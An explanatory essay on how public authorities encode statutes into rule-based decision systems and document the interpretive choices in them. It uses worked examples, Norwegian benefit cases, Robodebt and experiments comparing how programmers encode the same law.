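# Making rule-based legal decision systems checkable: documenting interpretive choices for authorities, appellants and courts

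## What rule-based legal systems do and who needs to check them

A rule-based legal system is a computer program that applies explicit if-then rules to the facts of a case to reach a legal conclusion, for example that a tenant qualifies for a housing allowance or that a taxpayer owes interest. Public authorities use such systems mainly where they must make the same kind of decision many thousands of times, as with benefits, taxes and traffic fines. People write the rules by hand from statutes, regulations and guidance, whereas machine-learning software extracts patterns from past data. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the AI systems that governments use into five classes and gives benefit administration as the standard example of the "hand-coded" class.

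Since people wrote the rules, other people ought to be able to read them and object to them. Controllability, the degree to which outsiders can check and contest a system's knowledge and inferences, varies a great deal between systems. "Control" here means checking, as in "passport control", rather than steering. Outsiders are all those who had no part in building the system, and they often include the officials who use it every day.

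### From facts to a conclusion

Take an invented statute that grants a housing allowance to anyone "who lives alone on a low income". Before a computer can apply it, somebody has to encode it, that is, turn the legal text into rules that the computer can execute. A development team might arrive at three:

- Entitlement rule: a person qualifies for the allowance if the person lives alone and has a low income.
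- Household rule: a person lives alone if the population register lists no other adult at the address.
- Income rule: a person has a low income if the latest tax assessment shows less than 20,000 euros.

These rules make up the knowledge base. A separate component, the inference engine, applies them to the facts of a case. Gordon, in *Legal Knowledge Systems*, adds two parts to the standard design: a tool for lawyers and engineers to write the rules, and a dialogue component that handles questions and answers. Designers separate the rules from the engine to make maintenance easier. When parliament raises the income limit, the team changes the income rule without changing the engine.

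Suppose Anna applies. The register lists no other adult at her address, and her assessment shows an income of 17,000 euros. A forward-chaining engine starts from these two facts and looks for rules whose conditions they satisfy. The household rule establishes that Anna lives alone, and the income rule establishes that she has a low income. Both conclusions now count as facts, and together they satisfy the entitlement rule. The engine stops when no rule yields anything new.

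An engine that chains backwards starts with the question of whether Anna qualifies. It finds the entitlement rule, whose conclusion answers that question, and turns the rule's two conditions into new questions. Each leads to another rule, until the engine reaches a fact that no rule can supply. The system then fetches that fact from a register or asks the user. If the register shows a second adult at Anna's address, the search can end without asking what she earns.

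Some engines combine the two methods. DataLex, a system for legal applications from the Australasian Legal Information Institute (AustLII), applies every rule it can to the facts it has before it asks the user a question, according to AustLII's *DataLex inferencing software logic and assumptions*. Where several rules lead to the same conclusion, it tries them from the top down unless the developer sets another order. The order in which a developer writes the rules can therefore affect which ground for a decision comes up first.

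Whichever way the engine works, it can keep a trace, which is a list of the facts and rules the system used to reach a particular conclusion. Anna's trace contains the register entry, the tax assessment, the three rules and the conclusions they produced.

### What a trace can settle

If the register lists a second adult, Bram, at Anna's address, the system refuses the allowance, and its reasoning contains no mistake. The trace shows the register entry, the household rule that failed because of it, and the entitlement rule that failed as a result.

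Anna may still have a good case. Bram may have moved out in the spring, so that the register is out of date. Or he may still live there as a lodger with his own kitchen, and Anna argues that a person who keeps her own household "lives alone" under the statute. The trace is identical in both situations.

Anyone checking such a decision therefore has to ask separately whether the program followed its rules, whether those rules state the law correctly, and whether the facts were right. A trace shows only whether the program followed its rules. To find out whether the household rule states the law correctly, Anna's lawyer needs the statute, its drafting history, the case law, and the team's reasons for using a register entry as the test of living alone. To find out whether the facts were right, somebody has to establish where Bram lives.

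The limit of the trace has been known since the early days of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's advice. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes informal trials in the spring of 1979, in which medical students and fellows ran a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis and asked questions aloud. From its code and its trace, the program could show that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 when a patient's calcium was high. It could not show the reason, which is that excess calcium makes the heart more sensitive to the drug. The programmers had needed that knowledge to write the rule, but the program could run without it. The legal counterpart of the medical reason is an interpretive choice, a decision during development to give a legal text one meaning where others were possible.

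A program can reason correctly from its rules and still get the law wrong. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) turned most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into if-then rules. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A common programming convention treats whatever the program cannot prove as false. If a program applies this convention throughout to a foundling whose parents are unknown, it cannot prove that a parent qualifies, so it concludes that none does, counts this as the contrary shown, and fails to grant citizenship. This result follows the rules but is the opposite of what the Act intends. Sergot and colleagues worked around the problem, partly by putting the difficult questions to the user. They also noted that although one can rigorously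 derive conclusions from axioms, "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves".

The facts also cause problems, because in mass administration they mostly come from another organisation's database. Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, describe "chain decisions", in which one agency decides on data that another agency supplies. Several agencies may treat a wrong entry as true until someone corrects it. The paper's examples include living people registered as dead.

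The border between fact and law is also less firm than a trace makes it look. Schartum (2016), in *Law and algorithms in the public domain*, gives the example of a statute that uses the term "retired person". To automate the statute, an agency has to choose which pension registers will represent the term, and membership in one of those registers then appears in the system as a plain fact. Anna's household rule works the same way, so someone who disputes the "fact" that Anna shares her home may be disputing a legal choice.

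### When an official only signs

Authorities use these systems for decision support and for automated decisions. In decision support, the system proposes or prepares a decision that an official then takes. In automated decisions, the system takes all or part of the decision without a human assessment. Weitzenboeck (2021), in *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making*, explains that under European data protection law, human oversight counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. If nobody actively assesses the system's result before it becomes a decision, the decision remains automated even if an official signs it.

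A caseworker who sees "refuse" on the screen, with Bram's register entry below it, can telephone Anna and ask about Bram. That may catch a wrong fact, but it will not catch a wrong reading of "lives alone", because the development team fixed that reading long before and the screen doesn't show that there was a choice. Schartum compares encoded rules with the circulars in which ministries instruct their staff. Officials can read a circular and follow or ignore it, and ministries usually write one after problems have come up in real cases. A team that encodes a statute, however, has to resolve every question before the first case arrives, and the program then applies the answers without exception. To catch a wrong reading, an official has to check the decision carefully and be able to see the choice the team made.

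### Who has to be able to check

Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, point out that the explanation people need depends on their relationship to the system. They also warn that although hand-written rules avoid the opacity of neural networks, such rules do not make a system explainable. Timmer and Rietveld similarly note that specialists can follow how such a system gets its results, but a complex one may look like a black box to a lay user. Four kinds of reader matter most for legal decisions.

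The authority is responsible for the decision even if a contractor or a central computing department wrote the rules. Before the system goes live, it must be able to find out which interpretations of the law the rules contain, who approved those interpretations, and which data the rules rely on. Technical verification helps only in part. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the experts who build the models at the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration ask whether the system uses every variable and whether it can produce every output from the given inputs. Anna's three rules would pass both tests whether the household rule was right or wrong.

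The authority also has to look at results across many cases. Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of intersecting rules can exceed what a person can grasp, and that a reader may understand a rule perfectly without seeing how it affects people. In their hypothetical example, a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment looks neutral but may exclude women who have been on maternity leave.

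An appeal body is an authority or tribunal below the courts that reviews a decision at the request of the person affected. Its members start from a single file and must be able to tell whether the outcome depends on a disputed fact or a disputed rule. If Bram has moved out, they can correct Anna's case and close it. If the household rule does not match the statute, every applicant with a lodger has received the same wrong answer, including those who never appealed. To judge this, the members need the wording of the rule, the provision it implements, and the interpretations the team rejected, but they often lack this information. Timmer and Rietveld cite research by the Dutch legal scholar Marlies van Eck, who found that the decision rules behind automated decisions are frequently unavailable in a form that anyone can assess, and considered this a possible breach of the right of defence.

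The people the scheme is meant for include some who have never applied because a website or a neighbour told them they would not qualify. All of them need to know, in ordinary language, the conditions as the system actually applies them, what data it uses about them and how to correct those data. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which tests explanations in California's food assistance programme, warns that an explanation can sound plausible and yet omit the legal authority for the decision or misstate the conditions. To check her decision, Anna needs at least to be told that "lives alone" meant "no other adult in the register", because otherwise she cannot know that there is anything to contest.

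A court has to decide whether the encoded reading is lawful, so judges need exactness more than simplicity. They must be able to establish which version of the rule applied on the day of the decision, what the authority relied on in choosing it, and whether the authority had the power to make that choice. Schartum compares three forms in which an authority could disclose its rules. Plain language is accessible but less precise than the program. Pseudocode, a semi-formal description that programmers work from, is close to the rules the system runs, but it is detailed and suits mainly experts. The program code is complete and exact, but almost nobody can read it. None of the three would serve Anna and a judge equally well, so an authority will usually need more than one, with a reliable link between them.

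Schartum acknowledges that openness creates work for the agency. If the rules are public and courts may prefer another reading, people will complain, and complaints from even a small percentage of taxpayers would be a heavy burden for an agency that automated to save work. That burden is real, but it is a weak argument for leaving the rules undocumented, because the agency would be saving money by avoiding complaints that might be justified.

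### From Norwegian housing benefit to the present

Programs for administering taxes and social benefits long predate the idea of legal knowledge bases, and Gordon attributes a large part of IBM's growth in the 1950s to them. Their developers wrote them as step-by-step procedures that mixed the law with case handling in the code, and most administrative software was still written this way when Gordon described it in the mid-2000s. Such a program is harder to check because it contains no separate rule that a lawyer could compare with the statute.

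According to Schartum, Norway's Housing Benefit System of 1972 was the first legal decision process in the country's administration to involve no human assessment. Research on separately stated rules began in the same decade. The best-known example dates from the summer of 1983, when Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act into rules in two months, without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete set would contain about 500 rules. About 150 of them, on acquiring citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

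The program chained backwards from a question such as whether Peter was a British citizen on a given date. When it asked who Peter's father was, the user could type "why" to see the rule that required the answer. After the conclusion, the user could type "how" to follow the derivation. But the user could not see, for instance, that the encoding made a foundling a citizen from the date of discovery, although the Act points to the date of birth. Sergot and colleagues disclosed that choice and their reasons for it in the article. They intended the program as an experiment, not a working system, so little depended on it. In an authority's system, the same choice would affect real people, and there would be no article to explain it.

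Working systems followed within a few years. The Australian company SoftLaw, founded in 1989, built one for the Department of Veterans' Affairs after an audit found inconsistent decisions, inadequate reasons and wrongly calculated entitlements. SoftLaw claimed an 80 per cent gain in productivity, but Gordon advises readers to be sceptical until independent researchers confirm it. In universities, enthusiasm gave way to disappointment. Timmer and Rietveld recall that the systems were costly to maintain and could not match a human expert's analysis, and that many Dutch research groups in the field disappeared.

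Administrative use continued regardless. Timmer and Rietveld report that Dutch agencies for tax, social insurance and employee insurance redistribute over 150 billion euros a year, mainly through processes of this kind. Their survey provides limited evidence for judging those agencies, though, because they interviewed only 15 people in 2018, most of them practitioners who worked on automating contracts, and their account of government relies largely on Van Eck's study and one by Mariette Lokin. Lokin examined systems at the tax and immigration authorities and found that the models behind them were often not based on a direct analysis of the legislation. Timmer and Rietveld call the shortage of research remarkable, given how long the systems have been in use.

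Several countries now use such systems routinely. Weitzenboeck reported in 2021 that Norway had fully automated most tax decisions for individuals, as well as decisions on more than 70 per cent of student loan applications and most housing benefit applications. The Dutch tax administration writes rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch. According to *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025), computers can process RegelSpraak, and both lawyers and developers can understand it.

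Supporters of a newer movement, Rules as Code, want governments themselves to produce an executable version of the law, ideally while drafting it. In 2022, Mowbray and colleagues still called government involvement tentative and saw few running applications. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists more: France's public finance administration has encoded parts of its tax law in the Catala language, New South Wales has encoded its community gaming regulation and built a compliance tool on it, and an Australian federal pilot is moving to a production platform.

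## Where interpretation enters when law is turned into rules

Teams that encode a statute read it more slowly than almost anyone else. *Pålitelig og tillitsverdig digital velferdsforvaltning* (Köhler-Olsen, Fossestøl et al., 2026) describes this work at Nav, Norway's labour and welfare administration, where the researchers observed meetings in 2023 and 2024. Lawyers took their colleagues through the National Insurance Act section by section and then word by word. In one meeting, the team spent two hours working out what data ten legal conditions required, and the document listed another 180.

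Interpretation was difficult partly because nobody had a case in front of them. An official who applies a vague provision can rely on its core meaning until a doubtful case arises, and the facts of that case then help to narrow the question. Some of Nav's lawyers doubted that anyone could give a final, precise reading without such facts. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues noticed that the teams were uncomfortable when a reading remained uncertain but the code needed a definite one.

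Interpretive choices tend to come up at the same eight points: vague terms, discretion, conflicting sources, unstated exceptions, periods and dates, rounding, default values for missing facts, and the registers that supply the facts. A developer can check each provision against this list, but the list does not determine whether the team has the authority to make a particular choice.

### Vague terms and discretion

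A vague term clearly covers some cases and leaves others in doubt. One provision that the Nav teams worked on depends on whether a person had "reasonable ground". When the lawyers asked caseworkers how they applied it, they got varied examples. Decisions of the social security tribunal, Trygderetten, provided examples that were just as varied. Someone wrote the examples down and the discussion moved on, but the observers could not tell what happened to them afterwards.

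A team in this position might encode a closed list of accepted grounds, let the applicant tick a box, or send every such case to an official. With a closed list, the system will refuse an applicant who has a good reason that the team did not anticipate.

Discretion lets an authority choose among several lawful outcomes, whereas a court can correct the authority's interpretation of a vague term. Norway's Social Services Act, for example, leaves the amount of financial assistance largely to the local office. The office must still pursue the purpose of the Act, ignore irrelevant considerations, treat people alike unless there is a good reason not to, and avoid grossly unreasonable results. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues think a program could comply with some of these limits quite well, since a factor that nobody encoded cannot affect its result. But the program cannot judge whether the standard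 rate is reasonable for a particular family. If a team encodes only the standard rate, it has therefore decided for the office that the office will never depart from that rate.

Nav has argued that discretion is suitable for automation where circulars already limit it closely, and the government has agreed. This is plausible for ordinary cases, but code lacks the leeway that circulars leave officials in unusual ones.

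### Conflicting sources and unstated exceptions

Statute, case law and everyday practice sometimes conflict. Sivilombudet's *Brev til Nav Oppfolging av ombudets uttalelse foreldrepenger* (2021), a letter from Norway's parliamentary ombudsman, concerns one such conflict, over parental benefit. Nav and the tribunal followed a reading that, in the ombudsman's view, had little support in the wording of the Act. The ministry had also described the law in line with that practice in later bills. The ombudsman accepted that the tribunal's practice carried considerable weight, but not enough to give the rules a meaning that lacked a proper basis in statute. Anyone encoding parental benefit at the time would have had to choose between the wording and the practice, and the caseworkers involved knew the practice.

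Nav's teams hold meetings to find such gaps. One gap concerned the reports that people must regularly send in while they receive work assessment allowance, a benefit for people whose illness limits their ability to work. Parliament intended the reports for both control and personal follow-up, but the offices used them only for control and followed people up by other means. A new system could be designed to use the reports for both purposes or only for control.

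Unstated exceptions are harder to spot. Suppose a statute requires an authority to refuse applications that arrive after 31 March, and an applicant lay unconscious in hospital until 2 April. She may have a good claim under a general principle that the provision doesn't mention. Proportionality is an unwritten principle of this kind in Norwegian law. It makes a decision unlawful if the burden on a person is too heavy for what the decision achieves, even if a statute authorises it. Louis de Koker points out in a contribution to *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020) that encoded exceptions cover only the situations that the coders anticipated. A deadline rule that provides no way to refer a case to an official therefore interprets the law as having no exceptions, although the team may never have discussed the point.

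### Periods, dates and rounding

A benefit might require "three months' residence". Someone who arrives on 1 February in a non-leap year completes three calendar months on 1 May, but 90 days only on 2 May. If she applies on 1 May, the outcome depends on whether the developer coded the requirement as three calendar months or as 90 days.

Individual dates can also require interpretation. A person born on 29 February 2008 turns 18 in 2026, a year without a 29 February. Many general-purpose date libraries return either 28 February or 1 March, so the developer never notices that there was a choice. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) treats the direction of rounding as a legal rule in its own right. Programs in Catala, the language France's finance administration uses for tax law, stop with an error by default when a calculation requires such rounding.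 The developer then has to specify a direction and should justify it, for instance by citing a legal source. The researchers applied this to the Catala program for French housing benefit, where three articles of French law compare a person's age with a fixed limit. They decided to round up in all three cases.

When a program rounds amounts of money, the result depends on when it rounds as well as on whether it rounds up or down. If an allowance comes to 86.60 euros a month and the program rounds down to whole euros every month, the recipient gets 1,032 euros a year. If it rounds down only the annual total of 1,039.20 euros, the recipient gets 1,039. A recipient is unlikely to go to court over seven euros, but for 100,000 recipients the difference is 700,000 euros a year.

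### Missing facts and registers

If an applicant leaves the field for her partner's income blank, the program could enter zero, refuse the application, or hold the case and prompt her for the figure. Entering zero gives her the benefit of the doubt, while refusing places the burden of proof on her. Turning the British Nationality Act into a program required the same kind of choice about foundlings.

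A less visible option is an online form that cannot be submitted until every field is complete. One person at Nav told Köhler-Olsen and colleagues that applicants who could not document a claim used to eventually receive a refusal, which they could appeal. Now they cannot submit the application, so there is no decision to appeal and no trace to examine.

When the facts come from a register, the team chooses which register stands for the legal concept. In Anna's housing allowance case, the income rule used the latest tax assessment. If she had lost her job in January, the assessment would still show last year's wages, while a payroll register would show that they had stopped. But the payroll register might leave out what she earns from self-employment. Another authority usually designed the register for its own purposes, so its categories may not match those of the statute.

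### One supplement, three totals

An invented statute shows how several of these choices combine. It grants a supplement of 20 per cent of the amount by which monthly income falls below 1,500 euros. Dina applies for April, May and June. The payroll register shows 900, 2,100 and 1,200 euros for those months. The May figure includes 900 euros of holiday pay.

The team has to decide whether to calculate each month separately or to use the average over the three months. It also has to decide whether holiday pay counts as income. That makes four readings:

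| Reading | Income used (euros) | Shortfall below 1,500 | Supplement for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month by month, holiday pay counts | 900; 2,100; 1,200 | 600; 0; 300 | 120 + 0 + 60 = 180 |
| Three-month average, holiday pay counts | 1,400 each month | 100 each month | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| Month by month, holiday pay left out | 900; 1,200; 1,200 | 600; 300; 300 | 120 + 60 + 60 = 240 |
| Three-month average, holiday pay left out | 1,100 each month | 400 each month | 3 × 80 = 240 |

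Depending on the reading, Dina gets 60, 180 or 240 euros, and the trace looks faultless each time. Under the first reading, it shows the register entry of 2,100 euros for May, the comparison with 1,500 and a supplement of zero for that month. Under the second, it shows a total of 4,200 euros divided by three, a shortfall of 100 and a monthly supplement of 20. Under the readings that leave holiday pay out, it shows 900 euros subtracted from May's pay before the same kind of calculation. Every figure comes from the register or the statute, or follows correctly from an earlier line. A reader of the second trace can at least see that the program averaged, but the first trace has no line about averaging, so its reader would have to think of that alternative unprompted.

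Averaging changes the result because of the point at which the calculation cuts off at zero. Month by month, the program does this before it adds the months together:

0.2 × (600 + 0 + 300) = 180

With an average, the good month enters the sum as a negative number:

0.2 × (600 − 600 + 300) = 60

May's income was 600 euros above the 1,500-euro threshold. Averaging sets that surplus against the shortfalls in April and June, which costs Dina 20 per cent of 600 euros, or 120 euros. Both methods would have given the same total if all three months had been below the threshold, because there would have been no surplus to set off, and both would have given nothing if all three had been above it. The choice matters only when income is above the threshold in one month and below it in another. Under this statute, averaging then always pays less, and it pays nothing if the surplus equals or exceeds the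 shortfalls.

The two choices interact because once the program leaves out the holiday pay, Dina's income is below 1,500 euros in every month and averaging no longer makes a difference. A team that tests its program only on applicants with steady wages will never discover that it made a choice about averaging. That choice affects people with seasonal work, irregular shifts or a lump sum in one month.

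Averaging caused large-scale harm under the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, in which the government used averages to estimate what benefit recipients had earned each fortnight. If the estimate indicated an overpayment, the government claimed it back as a debt. From December 2016 it sent demands for repayment and left recipients to show that they owed nothing. In December 2019, after a legal challenge, it conceded that this way of assessing debts was not valid. De Koker cites a 2020 press report that it would have to refund more than 400,000 debts worth about 550 million Australian dollars. He notes that Robodebt was not a Rules as Code project. It is relevant here only because the system applied an incorrect principle to every file it processed.

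### Norwegian disability benefit and the income register

The Norwegian ombudsman examined a similar problem with holiday pay in a real system in case SOM-2022-5067. In Norway, Nav reduces a person's disability benefit if they earn more than a certain limit. A regulation exempts some kinds of pay, including certain compensation payments and income from a job that the person has left for good, typically holiday pay.

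Sivilombudet's *Forhåndsvarsling ved automatiserte vedtak om reduksjon i uføretrygd* (2023) describes how the system worked. Every month from April, the system collected income data from A-ordningen, a shared register to which employers report wages. If a recipient seemed likely to pass the limit by the end of the year, Nav sent a warning. If the recipient had already passed it, the system reduced the benefit for the rest of the year without further notice and without an official reviewing the case.

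The register did not contain enough detail to tell exempt pay from other pay. The system therefore counted all pensionable income (income that counts towards a pension) towards the limit. Recipients with exempt income had to contact Nav after the decision. The case began in October 2022, when a lawyer told the ombudsman about a recipient whose benefit Nav had reduced because of income that should not have counted. The recipient complained, and Nav reversed the reduction after three days.

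If a recipient went over the limit only because of exempt pay, the system could not reach the right result, however accurately the employer had reported. The ombudsman later wrote in a consultation response, Sivilombudet's *Høringsinnspill* (2025), that some decisions had therefore always been wrong. A trace of such a decision would still contain a correct register entry, the correct limit and a correct subtraction.

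The directorate in charge of Nav argued that most income does count, and that reducing the benefit early spares people a large repayment claim after the annual settlement. It also argued that the settlement ensured nobody lost money overall. Nav had told recipients which kinds of income to report when it granted the benefit. The ombudsman had some sympathy with this defence, but observed that the authority had in principle accepted a system it knew would get some cases wrong. The settlement may correct the annual total, but it does not help someone pay the rent in the months when the benefit is too low.

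The ombudsman formally concluded that Nav had no legal basis for reducing the benefit without advance notice, which the directorate had by then conceded. On the register, the ombudsman only questioned whether the provisions were suitable for full automation if the system could not separate the two kinds of income. The case is therefore weak authority for the claim that the default itself was unlawful, and the ombudsman's statement does not include the number of people affected. The case is much better evidence of how such a default comes about. The team needed a fact that the register lacked, so it used the answer that was right for most people.

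The regulation allowed but did not require Nav to reduce the benefit during the year, so Nav could have asked recipients first or waited for the settlement. The directorate acknowledged that it had a strong reason to notify recipients in advance, because it depended on them for information about exempt income.

According to a ministry consultation letter, Arbeids- og inkluderingsdepartementet's *Høring av forslag til endringer i lov om folketrygd*, the limit on what recipients may earn later rose, on 1 October 2026, from 0.4 to 1 times the "basic amount", the unit in which Norway calculates social security. Fewer people should now cross the limit, but raising it does not separate holiday pay from wages.

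### Do clear provisions need interpretation?

A provision may need interpretation even when it is clear and leaves no discretion. Many people who work on automation would accept that phrases like "reasonable ground" need interpretation, but would object that when a provision gives a number, the developer only has to type it in. The Danish capital's administration, Københavns Kommune (2026), starts from the principle that an authority can automate a decision, or part of one, only if purely objective criteria govern it, meaning factual criteria fixed in advance. This test is sensible because it keeps the most open-ended provisions out of the program, but a provision that passes it may still have more than one possible reading.

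Even a numerical condition can need interpretation, as Norwegian sick pay shows. The National Insurance Act requires that a person's capacity for paid work has fallen by at least 20 per cent. The Supreme Court had to decide what the 20 per cent measures, although the condition looks objective. On 2 November 2021, it held that a person's income need not have fallen by that much. The benefits agency, Nav, then issued a press release, *Sykmeldte kan ha fått avslag på feil grunnlag*, inviting people to come forward if they thought it had wrongly refused them. Nav expected only a few cases and mostly small sums, so the old reading, though wrong, had probably worked for nearly everyone.

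The disability benefit system would have passed the filter too. The directorate described its assessment as entirely schematic, with no discretion. This accurately described the program, which compared one number with another. But somebody had already interpreted the law when deciding what the first number would include.

Grammar can also make a provision ambiguous, even when none of its words are vague. If a discount is available to "students and apprentices under 25", a 30-year-old student qualifies only if the age limit applies to apprentices alone. A developer who reads the phrase one way may not notice the other reading, and people who encode the same text independently often produce different rules.

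Laurence Diver, a researcher on law and computing, goes further in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, arguing that legal rules have to be interpreted when someone applies them, in light of the circumstances. On this view, even the most careful team cannot finish interpreting the rules in advance. That seems right for unusual cases, but it's a poor guide to the thousands of files in which nobody would dispute the reading. Jeffrey Barnes, a specialist in statutory interpretation and a contributor to the comments by Barnes and colleagues, warns against both overstating and underestimating the scope for interpretation. He cites Australia's highest court for the view that a provision's legal meaning is ordinarily its grammatical meaning. He also insists that events after a law has passed can raise doubts about its meaning, and that plain drafting reduces doubts but doesn't remove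 them.

Whether a provision is clear therefore depends partly on the facts it is applied to. The supplement statute is clear for someone who earns 1,000 euros every month and receives no holiday pay, but for Dina it has three possible results. A developer who thinks a provision is clear can test this by looking for a realistic applicant for whom two defensible readings lead to different outcomes. If a serious search finds no such applicant, there is little to document. The search needs someone who knows both the law and the data, because a lawyer may not know what the payroll register combines and a programmer may not know that holiday pay has a special status.

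Better drafting can leave the developer fewer choices. Parliament could define monthly income as the amount in the payroll register for that calendar month, which would settle both questions in Dina's case. The Norwegian regulation did this only in part. One section allows Nav to reduce the benefit based on register data, and another exempts kinds of pay that the register cannot identify. Each section is clear on its own, and the conflict appears only when someone tries to encode them together.

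## How far people and language models differ when they encode the same law

A developer has to notice that a law can be read in two ways before looking for an applicant whose outcome depends on the reading. To find out how often people overlook such a choice or settle it differently, researchers have given several people the same legal text and compared their encodings.

### One speed limit, 52 programmers

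Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The rule seemed to need no interpretation, because a car is either above the limit or it isn't. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Each worked alone and had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets, using speed readings from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius and a file of speed limits.

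When programmers each wrote a program to enforce a speed limit, some programs issued no tickets for a commute and others, given the same commute, issued one for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, gives figures for two groups of programmers with different instructions. The drive lasted 66 minutes, and the driver rarely exceeded the limit of 55 miles an hour and never by more than 10. Programs from the group told to implement "the letter of the law" issued 498 tickets, and those from the group told to implement its intent issued one. These are presumably typical figures for each group, since each programmer's program produced its own count.

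An invented example shows how the number of tickets can vary so much. Suppose the car reports its speed once a second. It is above the limit for 40 seconds, below it for 5 and above it again for 20, and it never exceeds the limit by more than 4 miles an hour. A program that treats every reading above the limit as an offence issues 60 tickets. One that treats each unbroken stretch as an offence issues two, or one if it ignores dips of less than ten seconds. With a tolerance of 5 miles an hour, it issues none. The programmers had a continuous stream of readings, so they had to decide where one speeding offence ends and the next begins, which nobody had needed to do when a police officer took a single reading with a speed gun.

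The gap between 498 tickets and one suggests that one line in an assignment can determine what a system does. It does not measure how much programmers differ, because the two groups had different instructions. The accounts disagree about what those instructions were. Ars Technica, quoting the researchers' paper, describes one group with the letter of the law, one with a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked, and one that also heard the specification explained. The quoted sentence about the second group is ungrammatical, so it may be missing words, perhaps including the instruction to follow the law's intent.

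The experiment also doesn't establish which count was right, since the researchers had no official answer to compare the programs with. One ticket is closer to what a driver would expect from the police, who usually tolerate a few miles an hour over the limit, but that tolerance is a habit of enforcement and not part of the speed limit. Practical Ethics distinguishes the complaint that a program gets something factually wrong from the complaint that it leaves out discretion people would rather keep. The second complaint has some force here, because the test car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

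Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and she would have agreed if she could build in a back door for herself. The programmers evidently doubted the results but had not acted on those doubts while writing the code. The researchers recommended a written specification, rigorous testing and code that outsiders can examine.

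### Three legally trained coders and the Copyright Act

Unlike the West Point students, the three participants in the experiment that Witt et al. describe in *Encoding Legislation* had legal training. They were research assistants who had already encoded Australian legislation together. In late 2020 they spent two weeks on Australia's Copyright Act 1968, with up to seven and a half hours for each week's task.

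In the first week, each of them encoded the same four exceptions, which allow "fair dealing" with a work for purposes such as research or reporting the news. They could not communicate with one another. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers told them to encode only the statute, not the case law.

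The participants used a language called Turnip, which requires coders to define every term before they use it in a rule. Most of their terms were statements that are either true or false, such as "is a person". A program then compared each pair of versions using this measure:

similarity = number of shared terms ÷ average number of terms in the two versions

In the first week, one participant defined 60 terms and another 106, an average of 83. Even if all 60 terms had also appeared in the longer list, the score could not have exceeded 72 per cent. It was in fact 1.26 per cent, which corresponds to about one shared term. The researchers applied the same measure to whole rules. These are the averages over the three pairs of participants:

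| What the program compared | Week 1, no meeting | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as the participants wrote them | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as the participants wrote them | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The researchers did the "cleaning" by hand, making the spelling of terms uniform, removing words such as "the" and "a", putting verbs into the present tense and repairing rules that would not run. When they repeated the automatic comparison, the similarity of terms in the first week had risen from about 4 to about 40 per cent, so a good part of the original disagreement was only about what to call things. Witt et al. warn, however, that adjusting the form of a rule to suit the programming language can accidentally change its meaning.

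In their introduction, Witt et al. credit validation, a combination of manual and automatic checks, with the rise from 4.27 to 57.64 per cent. But both figures come from the versions before cleaning, and the change between the weeks was the meeting. The meeting's effect is also hard to judge. The program counted how many terms the participants shared, so agreeing on a list of terms was almost bound to raise the score. The participants also encoded different sections each week, and those in the second week may have been easier to encode alike. Witt et al. say that the weeks are not directly comparable and that three people are too few for general conclusions.

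Rules scored lower than terms partly because a rule can match only if all its terms match. If a rule has three terms and each has a 58 per cent chance of matching, independently of the others, all three match about one time in five. The participants must also arrange the terms in the same way. A low score for rules therefore does not mean that the three versions would decide most cases differently.

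### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Some of the remaining differences were harmless. To encode "if A or B, then C", a coder can write one rule with two alternative conditions or two rules with one condition each. Both give C in the same cases, but the comparison counts them as different.

Other differences look like harmless matters of programming style but may change the result when a fact is missing. The Act gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", the exclusive right to rent out a sound recording of it commercially. One participant wrote a single rule with the condition that the work is not a computer program. Another wrote a general rule that grants the right, an exception for computer programs and a statement that the exception prevails. Witt et al. consider both technically sound. Yet in the logic they describe, a rule applies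 only once all its conditions have been established. If nobody has entered whether the work is a computer program, the first version cannot grant the right, while the second grants it because nothing has triggered the exception.

The participants also differed in how finely they divided the text. For the research exception, one used a single term, "research or study", while another used eight, which separated research from study and, for example, teaching from lecturing. An Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was "research" and whether it was "study", so Witt et al. think the single term risks departing from the law. They recommend starting with fine divisions and later merging any that prove unnecessary.

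A clearer legal difference concerned the word "shall". The Act lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether a use for research is fair. One of the three participants encoded these as ordinary statements, not as obligations. A system built on that version might treat a mandatory consideration as optional. The similarity score gives this difference no more weight than a different name for the same term.

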